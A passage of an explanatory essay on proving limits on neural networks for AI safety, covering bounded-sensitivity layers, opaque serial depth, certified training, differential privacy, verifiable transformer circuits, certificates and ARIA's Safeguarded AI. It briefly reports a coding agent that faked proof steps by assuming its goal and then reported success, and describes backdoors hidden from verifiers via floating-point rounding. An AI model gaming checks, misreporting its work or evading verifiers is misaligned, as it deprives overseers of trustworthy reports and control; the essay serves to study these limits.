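The answer does not cover harm in the content of an output. A chatbot's text has to depend on most of what the chatbot computes, and any part that can influence the text can help make it deceptive. A limit could forbid one suspicious part from affecting the text, but somebody would first have to identify that part as responsible for deception, which again requires a map. Exact independence also usually fails in a trained network unless the designers build it in.

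Designers can also try to build concepts into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model in which every prediction is a weighted sum of concept activations, which makes each concept's contribution easy to calculate and limit. But this structure alone does not ensure that the model learns useful concepts, so a limit on the activation labelled "deception" would work as intended only if training had made that activation represent deception.

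## Building networks so that limits can be proved

Most of the proofs so far concern networks whose designers didn't plan to prove anything about them. A designer who does can choose where the guarantee will come from. Some guarantees come from the architecture. The small network's ReLUs never produce a negative number, whatever the weights are, and attention shares always add up to 1. Such limits hold before training and still hold after any retraining. A guarantee can also come from the training procedure, if the procedure restricts which weights it can produce. Otherwise somebody has to check the finished weights, as in the proof that h1 + h2 stays below 2.5.

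An outside auditor needs different evidence depending on where a guarantee comes from. If it comes from the architecture, the auditor reads the design and confirms that the deployed model follows it. If it comes from a check on the weights, anyone who has the weights can rerun the check, but has to do so again after every update. If it comes from training, the weights file usually contains no trace of it, so the auditor needs a trustworthy record of the training run.

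### Layers that cannot magnify a change

The sensitivity cap introduced earlier, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖, is hard to prove tightly for an ordinary network. It is easy to prove if each layer has its own cap. If one layer magnifies a change at most K1 times and the next at most K2 times, the two together magnify it at most K1 · K2 times. ReLUs never magnify a change, so only the weights affect a layer's cap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks built from capped layers.

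Suppose the bars now stand for ordinary straight-line distance. In the small network, the weights into the hidden layer stretch every change by exactly √2, and the output weights stretch a change by at most √2. The product, 2, is also the true maximum for the whole network. Dividing all the weights by √2 lowers each layer's maximum to 1 and halves the output. Neither the output nor the pair of hidden activations can then change by more than the input does.

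A single run of a network like this is enough to prove how robust its output is at a given input. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the new output is 0.5, so no input less than 0.5 away can make it negative. The nearest input at which the output reaches zero is about 0.71 away, so the guarantee is correct but conservative. For a classifier with several scores, the safe distance is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2, because the top score can fall while another rises.

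The designer still has to keep the weights within the cap during training. An early method added a penalty for weights that stretch their inputs, but a penalty can leave the weights slightly over the limit. A stricter method trains unrestricted numbers and converts them into weights using a formula that can only produce acceptable ones, such as dividing a weight matrix by the largest factor by which it stretches any input. A third method changes the training algorithm so that each step moves from one acceptable set of weights to another.

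Multiplying caps gives poor bounds in deep networks. Twenty layers with a cap of 2 each have a combined cap of about a million, even if no change to the input actually grows that much. Layers that exactly preserve distances avoid this problem, but few operations can do so. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a filter applied to a single channel of an image preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image, with or without reversing the sign of its values. They therefore built an image classifier from shifts and distance-preserving matrices, and scaled it to 2 billion parameters.

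On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network classified 57.0 percent of the test images correctly. For 41.2 percent, it was correct and provably gave the same answer for any change to the image within a distance of 36/255. That distance is short, allowing a change of 14 percent of the range in one colour value, or of less than one of 255 brightness steps in every value of a 32-by-32-pixel picture. For a distance of 1, the figures fell to 41.0 and 22.4 percent. Ordinary classifiers get well over 80 percent of ImageNet right, so the loss of accuracy is large, although Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was still improving as they enlarged the network.

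Transformers are less suited to this approach. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the activations and has no fixed cap. Layer normalisation can greatly magnify small differences. Substitutes exist for both, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees that hold over distances comparable to those for image networks.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) capped the model's Lipschitz constant throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text with a cap of 10. To match the 39.4 percent accuracy of an ordinary baseline, they had to let the cap rise to 10^264, which is a valid bound but too large to rule out anything of interest.

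### Capping the computation a model can do without writing it out

Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps between two readable points, is also a property of the architecture. It is much easier to apply to language models than a sensitivity cap, because calculating it mostly amounts to counting additions. Adding n numbers takes about log2 n steps if one adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

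depth ≈ L · (4 · log2 d + log2 S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations that pass between layers at each position, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 32 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, this gives

32 · (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624

Doubling d adds 128 steps, about 5 percent, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Developers can therefore make models much larger without making them much deeper. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

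These figures are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest possible breakdown of a network is usually intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that calculates such a bound in seconds. For Gemma 3 27B, it gives a depth bound of 14,856, which is 27 percent above the figure they had worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 11 billion, it gives only 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

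Other designs can greatly increase the depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Some experimental models feed their final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps would raise the depth in the example above from 2,624 to about 2.6 million. If a model can save activations in permanent memory, read them later and save the new results, the architecture sets no limit on depth.

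The earlier estimate that DiffusionGemma could be 48 times as deep as a comparable model comes from counting passes. With the automatic program's upper bounds, the ratio is about 29, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to want a cap. Under conjectures that most complexity theorists accept, short chains of steps cannot solve certain problems, including one form of planning, even with a great deal of parallel computation. A model with a low cap should therefore have to write out long plans. But the conjectures describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, not how much planning fits into 11,662 steps. The cap also doesn't ensure that the written reasoning is honest or complete.

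The measure has other weaknesses. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, which counts long chains of steps that do very little computing. Outsiders also can't calculate the depth of a secret architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's Astra model is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, but they don't know whether depth is what makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

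Developers who already use standard transformers currently give up nothing by keeping to a cap. That would change if designs with more unwritten computation turned out to be much more capable.

### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A network that has to be right for every small change to its inputs should instead minimise

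average over examples x of [the largest loss at any x′ near x]

Computing the largest loss exactly would require solving a hard verification problem for every example at every training step. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on that loss, computed with a relaxation, usually interval propagation. This steers the network towards weights for which intervals lose little precision. Tighter relaxations usually produce worse networks, apparently because they make the objective less smooth and so harder to minimise.

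Minimising the interval bound alone greatly reduces accuracy, so current methods combine it with training on attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) first trains a "teacher" network on slightly altered images chosen to fool it. It then trains a "student" with the same architecture to give the teacher's answers on altered images while keeping the interval bound low. The combined objective is no longer an upper bound on the worst loss, so the guarantee comes from running α,β-CROWN on the trained student instead of from the training itself.

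The table gives their results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the right answer for every permitted change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Change allowed in each value | Teacher, ordinary accuracy | Student, ordinary accuracy | Student, certified accuracy |
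|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The teachers also appeared robust when attacked. With changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher resisted a strong set of attacks on 72.4 percent of the images and the student on 68.4 percent. But the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. The student is slightly easier to fool and noticeably less accurate, but its robustness can be proved.

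SortNet, a network with bounded-sensitivity layers, still has a higher certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.4 percent). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this setting from one of its comparisons because such networks are so clearly ahead.

Progress has been slower than the published figures suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods with the same search procedure and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Plain interval training, the oldest of the four, was still competitive for changes of 8/255. They also note that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using the same images on which they report results. Every method did worse when Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the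 settings.

All these experiments concern the outputs of image classifiers. The same approach could work for an internal limit. For example, training could penalise the small network whenever the interval bound on h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. But training could reduce the penalty just by rescaling the weights, so the penalty should apply to the units' contributions to the output or to activations at a fixed scale.

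### Limiting the influence of one training example

Differential privacy is a guarantee that does come from the training procedure itself. It was designed to stop a model from revealing personal data, and it works by limiting how much any single training example can affect the result. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. Take two training sets, A and B, that are identical except for one example. For every set M of possible models, differential privacy requires

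P(training on A gives a model in M) ≤ e^ε · P(training on B gives a model in M) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. M can be any set of models, so the guarantee also covers statements about internals. For example, M could be the set of all models in which a certain activation exceeds 0.1 on some prompt. If training without a certain document has a one in a million chance of producing such a model, then with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, adding the document can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

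The usual method changes each step of training. The program computes each example's adjustment to the weights separately and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length. It then sums the adjustments and adds random noise. One example can therefore shift the total by at most that length, and the noise is large enough to obscure the shift. A separate calculation adds up the small influence that an example can still have at each step.

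The noise makes the model worse. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has one billion parameters and was then the largest open language model trained from scratch in this way. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one example. Google judged its quality to be about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

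The guarantee weakens quickly when several examples have a combined effect, because ε grows in proportion to their number. For ten sequences, ε would be 20, and e^20 is about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. Differential privacy therefore offers little protection against somebody who plants the same hidden trigger in hundreds of documents. The guarantee also depends on the developer having added the noise, which an auditor can't confirm from the weights.

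### A transformer rebuilt so that a solver can check it

None of these methods proves anything about how a model carries out a task. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilt part of a language model so that a solver could check claims about a specific mechanism. The task is to close a quotation, which means the model should score the mark that matches the opening one, single or double, higher than the other. The claims compare only these two tokens, so another token may still score higher than both.

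Somani set out to prove four claims about a circuit, over a fixed list of prompts:

- It makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Its choice stays the same when irrelevant parts of the prompt change.
- Removing any one of its edges (the connections between its components) changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- Its choice stays the same if each of the final activations changes by up to 0.01.

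The method worked directly on a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. All four claims held for a circuit that closes quotations and for another that chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. Normalisation was the weak point. When Somani retrained the model with the same design, the verifier could not settle the fourth claim for half of the inputs, but a version without normalisation did not have this problem.

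The main experiment used a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Somani trained it with piecewise-linear attention, which often gives tokens a weight of exactly zero, and with piecewise-linear activation functions similar to ReLU. These changes raised the loss on ordinary web text from 3.134 to 3.197. Somani then removed all 25 normalisation operations over 5,000 more training steps by gradually replacing the standard deviation in each one with a fixed number. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so it can be merged into the next layer's weights. This raised the loss by only 0.0087, to 3.206.

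Finding an exact circuit in this model was difficult. In each round, Somani chose circuits using one set of prompts and tested them once on new prompts. The bracket circuits got 247 of 256 new prompts right in the first round and 255 of 256 in the second. In the last round, a bracket circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. A quotation circuit with 17 edges got one of 512 prompts wrong.

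Both tasks require the model to find the opening character and copy its type, so the bracket task is not inherently more complex, but training spread the bracket behaviour over much more of the network. Somani did not build a bracket circuit that could be verified.

For quotations, Somani replaced two attention heads with small programs that choose which tokens to attend to based on the tokens' identities and positions. This removed the products of activations that make attention hard to verify. Retraining the whole model restored its performance, but removing both programs afterwards did not change any of its choices, so the retrained model was closing quotations using other parts of the model.

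Most of that route existed before any programs were installed. With both heads disabled, the model already chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. Retraining only extended the route to the other 24.

Somani's solution was to freeze every weight except those that carry the programs' results into the rest of the model. Without the programs, the adjusted weights have no effect, and the model behaves exactly as it would have without the extra training. This training therefore cannot create a new way around the programs, although it leaves the old one in place.

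The final circuit has three edges. Information passes from the embedding to the first feed-forward layer, then to one program, and then to the scores for the two quotation marks. Somani proved all four claims for it over 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. For a given prompt, the program's selection is fixed and exact arithmetic determines which side of zero each unit is on, so the whole circuit reduces to a linear calculation. The fourth claim then needs only a division:

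safe change = (lead of the chosen mark) / (sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights)

For every prompt, changes of up to at least 0.01515 were safe, which exceeds the required 0.01. This is the only claim that covers a continuous range. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts, with and without each edge, would have settled the other claims.

The figure of 0.0087 covers only the removal of normalisation, so it understates the total drop in performance. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rose by about 11 percent from the original baseline to the finished model.

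The proof also applies only to the rebuilt model and does not show how the original attention heads worked. Even in the rebuilt model, the circuit is sufficient for the task but mostly unnecessary, because the older route still handles 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the programs are removed. Somani also records a very short artificial input, outside those prompts, that violates the claims.

### Sparse weights and extracted programs

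Training can also concentrate mechanisms in fewer parts of a network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Somani describes their circuits as unusually easy to read. One that closes quotations has the same outline as the rebuilt circuit. In both, an early layer detects the type of quotation mark and a later head copies it. Sparse weights alone don't guarantee anything, but they leave a verifier with fewer connections to analyse. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability.

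Another option is to extract a program that describes what a circuit does and use a solver to check whether the program and the circuit ever disagree. Somani tried this on circuits from the sparse models, using a small ReLU network as a stand-in for each circuit because the originals were hard to encode. For a bracket-counting task, the solver proved that the program and the stand-in agreed on every input in a limited set.

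For quotations, the program had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found that the program and the circuit disagreed on the sequence of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quotation mark, and the circuit chose a single one. The program's answer looks more sensible, but the program was meant to describe the circuit, so its description was wrong.

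A program that replaces part of a model doesn't have to match the original exactly, because it becomes part of what the developer deploys. Hayes and colleagues wrote Python programs that imitate attention patterns in GPT-2 models and replaced a substantial share of the attention heads with them, which raised perplexity moderately. They judged the programs by average performance, so their results don't guarantee any particular behaviour. A guarantee would still require verifying the rebuilt model.

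### What provability costs

The costs below were measured on different tasks and in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Whether they are low enough to justify a legal requirement is a separate question. "Largest model" means the largest one described above.

| Method | What it guarantees | Source of the guarantee | Largest model | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
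| Bounded-sensitivity layers, images | Outputs and hidden layers change no faster than the input | Architecture | 2 billion parameters | 57% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, against well over 80% |
| Bounded-sensitivity layers, text | The same, with a cap of 10 | Architecture and restricted training | 145 million parameters | 21% accuracy, against 39.4% |
| Cap on opaque serial depth | A limit on steps between readable points | Architecture | 91 billion parameters | None for standard transformers; rules out some new designs |
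| Certified training | Correct answers under small changes to particular inputs | Check of the finished weights | Seven-layer image classifier | 0.2 to 20 points of ordinary accuracy, compared with the teacher |
| Differential privacy | A limit on the influence of any one training example | Training procedure | 1 billion parameters | Quality about five years behind |
| Verifiable Transformers | Four claims about one circuit on 1,280 prompts | Check of the rebuilt model | About the size of the smallest GPT-2 | Perplexity up about 11% |
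| Sparse weights | Nothing without a further check | – | Small research models | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

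## What a proof about the network leaves unproved

A proof about a network is a theorem about a mathematical function. In a hospital or an aircraft, a program on a chip computes something close to that function, and its answers have effects that the theorem may not describe. The theorem can be true even when the computation or its effects go wrong.

### Rounding

In exact arithmetic, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 in the small network, but most computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.000000083, the exact activations are 1.000000083 and 0.999999917, and the computer rounds these to about 1.00000012 and 0.99999994. The exact sum of the rounded activations is about 2.00000006, which exceeds the limit. A 32-bit addition would not reveal the violation, because it would round the sum to 2.

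Rounding can't add 0.5 to numbers of this size, so it can't push the value past the limit of 2.5. An honest developer can usually allow for rounding by leaving some room between the proved maximum and the limit.

A dishonest developer can make the errors much larger. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the exact answer needs 25 binary digits and the format keeps only 24. Suppose a hidden unit adds 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216. A computer that adds them in this order gets 0, while one that starts with the two large numbers gets 1, the correct answer. Later layers can use this unit as a switch. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic finds that the unit always equals 1, so it doesn't check what the network does when the unit equals 0.

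Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding to give networks a backdoor that a leading complete verifier missed entirely. They suggested changing the weights very slightly as a defence. In the example above, changing one of the large numbers by a millionth would shift the unit's total by about 17, and the switch would stop working. But the researchers suspected that other numerical attacks were possible.

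Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to verified claims about networks that nobody had tampered with. They adjusted the brightness of a picture until a complete verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's answer. A rounding error could then change that answer, and they found nearby pictures that the running network misclassified even though the verifier had proved it would not.

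A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Its bounds then hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic. But the network in use also rounds, and its rounding varies between machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this with networks that detect the precision or the order of additions on the machine running them and change their behavior accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier the paper tested. Some processors add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a proof about the network in use would have to cover every order that might occur. Declaring a number type in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query doesn't remove this requirement.

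### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and have ordinary bugs too. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) takes the verification of aircraft software as its standard and lists soundness among the new difficulties that learned components bring.

The verification competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, which is least likely on the hardest questions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples. They train a network to give a wrong answer at one chosen input and right answers at the inputs that an ordinary attack finds nearby. The usual searches tend to miss the counterexample, but the designers know where it is, so any verifier that reports a proof must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers. A verifier that passes may still have bugs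 that none of these networks trigger.

General-purpose solvers have the same problem, even though they have been in use much longer. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that z3, which many program verifiers rely on, has had dozens of soundness bugs. Philipp's own project found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in several solvers, including z3.

Such bugs matter more when AI agents write the proofs. An agent rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work may exploit a bug or find an easier way to get the work accepted. Philipp cites a coding agent that got past failing proof steps by assuming what it had to prove, and then reported success.

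### Certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier answers "unsatisfiable", there is nothing to check unless it also writes out its proof in a certificate.

In the small network, a certificate for the limit of 2.5 can go through the four combinations of signs. When both hidden units are active, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, so a violation would need

2·x1 − 2.5 > 0

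while the domain requires

1 − x1 ≥ 0

The certificate for this case consists of two multipliers, 1 and 2. The checker multiplies the inequalities by them and adds the results:

1·(2·x1 − 2.5) + 2·(1 − x1) = −0.5

If both inequalities held, the left-hand side would be positive. But it equals −0.5, so no input satisfies both. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

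A verifier may take hours to find the multipliers and the right splits. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums match the certificate. It can use exact fractions, so it won't accept a wrong result caused by rounding in the verifier. But the certificate can be long, because a proof with a million final cases needs a million entries.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this worked in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later wrote a checker for these certificates in Imandra, a language with a built-in prover, which let them prove properties of the checker itself.

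Tools based on CROWN could in principle do something similar. A checker could recompute the bounds exactly from the slopes the tool found. The bounds would still be valid if rounding had moved the slopes slightly away from their best values.

Certificates for true-or-false puzzles work by naming the earlier lines that each step needs. Philipp gives the example of four clauses that can't all be true:

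1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. not A or B
4. not A or not B

The certificate first adds "A" as line 5, with references to lines 1 and 2. If A were false, line 1 would make B true, and line 2 would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction from lines 5, 3 and 4. Since A is true, line 3 makes B true, and line 4 fails. The checker never has to search because it follows these references, so the checker can be small enough to verify.

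Philipp had AI agents write verified checkers for several kinds of solver, none specialised in neural networks. A person reviews the specifications, but nobody reviews the code or the proofs. Most certificate formats have two checkers, written by separate agents and proved correct with different tools. When both run, a false certificate gets through only if both accept it. The program verifier Verus had sent 3,726 queries to the solver z3 while checking 20 pieces of software, including the new checkers. The system certified all of z3's answers.

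The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, so being small doesn't make a checker trustworthy. Even a proved checker depends on some unproved code. In one test, Philipp swapped the commands that end the program. The altered checker still passed verification, but it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict and protected the few lines that print it from further changes.

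Each result therefore comes with a list of what the user still has to trust, including the compiler, the programs that read the input files, and the human review of specifications. The system prevents agents from changing a specification after review, but if the reviewed specification is wrong, the agents will prove the wrong thing.

### The software and the machine

A certificate about a network does not cover the program that runs it. That program loads the weights, multiplies the matrices and passes on the answer, and a memory error in it could let an attacker replace any of these. Proofs about software can rule out such errors, but they used to take too much work for most projects. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the C compiler CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel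 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

AI has changed how much work such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

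The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the project automatically turned these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the test program. The proofs concern the compiled machine code for RISC-V chips, so they don't depend on the compiler. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

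Failed proof attempts led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

For most of the libraries, the project proved much less than the seL4 team did, because a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. OpenNET mentions one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its data format.

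Another version of zlib shows the limits of such proofs. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language with a proof checker. A tester then ran it 105 million times with Claude's help. The application code had no memory errors, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), but the tester found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, and the other let an attacker stop the program from working.

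Sometimes the proof is about a restatement of the program rather than the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had a model restate the company's agent software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But the proofs concern the Lean version, and somebody still has to show that the original behaves the same way. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in the remaining work being hard, but lean-zip supports their point.

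In June 2026, the research institute RAND published a report on verifying the software beneath AI systems. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the report's question as whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". The 123 libraries are good evidence that AI can now do much of that work. Neither RAND's question nor the library project concerns a model's weights, which are only data to the software that loads them, so a program fully proved correct will run a deceptive model as accurately as an honest one.

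Verified software is still useful for protecting the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities that let data cross some boundaries in only one direction and use formally verified protocols between their separate parts. This would make it harder to steal a model, or to replace it after someone has proved a limit on it.

Hardware faults can change the network's weights in memory without changing the file. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory locations so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring ones. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Any limit proved for the original weights is then no longer guaranteed.

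An outsider also needs to know that the proof applies to the model in use. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that two files are identical, but not which file a remote computer has loaded. Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verification, lists confirming which model is running among the open problems in the programme's plan, along with letting others check a proof without revealing secret details of the system.

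### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof can also cover an AI system's proposed actions rather than its internal operations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the system's action or plan meets the specification.

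Suppose an AI system proposes to send 80 megawatts through a power line that can carry 100. In the world model, unexpected demand can add at most 15 megawatts, and the specification is that the line never carries more than 100. The verifier can confirm that the load stays at or below 95, so the plan goes ahead. This check doesn't depend on how the AI system came up with the plan, or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

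This avoids the need for a map from activations to concepts such as deception. It also uses the AI system's own abilities, because the system can be required to supply the proof, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make this point in *Provably safe systems* (2023) and argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

The guarantee is only as good as the other two parts. If a heatwave adds 30 megawatts instead of 15, the line carries 110, even though the proof contains no mistake. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the design only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

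The design also needs outputs whose effects someone can model, such as a schedule for power stations, a piece of software or a chip design. A chatbot's advice to a stranger is unsuitable because its effects depend on what the stranger does with it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest question about this design is whether anyone can build its parts. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has run a programme on it since mid-2024. The programme's first thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which would allow an action only after checking its proof.

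The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for changing course. AI progressed faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also began to seem less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, by helping people use AI to build software, hardware and infrastructure they can verify.

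Much of the original design remains. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. A specification in that language could limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That goal is weaker but more realistic than proving that harm is impossible.

The programme also plans to rely on certificates. A direct proof of stability may be infeasible for a neural network that controls part of a power grid. AI could instead train a safety certificate, like those in the verification competition, and a small trusted checker would confirm that it is valid.

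Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs. On the power line, such a monitor could raise an alarm when unexpected demand passed 15 megawatts. The alarm would show that the model was wrong, though perhaps too late to save the line.

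The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's stated reasons for changing its aim concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, so the change doesn't show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. But one of the main funders of the idea no longer counts on the world adopting it soon.

### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has such models, or the data to run them, for the threats that matter most.

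One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that certain flaws in the landing software's code would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the total risk to software.

Dickson's main example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. A new virus might cause illness years after infection, so predicting its effects precisely would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered only one specially simplified cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

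A simulation also requires data on the starting state of whatever it simulates. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes, and predicting whether a message will mislead people might require modelling many brains. Dickson concludes that any guarantees about AI in the physical world will concern rough approximations over short periods.

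Defenders reply that they do not propose to prove this. A critical comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the original proposal was for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it never makes anything on the list requires no model of the human body. The comment also mentions computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials.

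This reply is correct about those proposals, but the narrower claim also protects people from fewer dangers. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, or two harmless-looking pieces that someone later joins into a dangerous one.

Defenders also point out that a proof need not simulate everything. A weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy, and one line of algebra proves that it can never swing further than that energy allows. Engineers already build bridges from design rules based on such arguments and on long experience with materials. An AI system could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows every rule.

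That would be useful, since it would catch an AI system that had ignored a rule. But confidence that bridges built to these rules stay up would still come from experience. There may be no such experience for an entirely new kind of threat, and an adversary may look for the conditions under which the rules fail.

Even ordinary software is difficult to prove harmless to everything around it. A developer can prove that a program never overflows its own memory. It is harder to prove that the program will never send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the specification would have to describe that database and every other system the program might reach.

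The dispute therefore depends on how much of the danger people can restate as a property of something they design. They can do this well for logins and lists of forbidden sequences, and reasonably well for power grids, where engineers have good models. I know of no comparable way to do this for persuasion or for harm from an unknown virus, and the defenders' examples don't provide one.

Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would make much difference to these models before it was too late. AI has since made proofs about software far easier to produce, as the 123 libraries show. This helps where the model and the specification already exist, but it provides no data about human bodies or societies.

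### An older argument about programs

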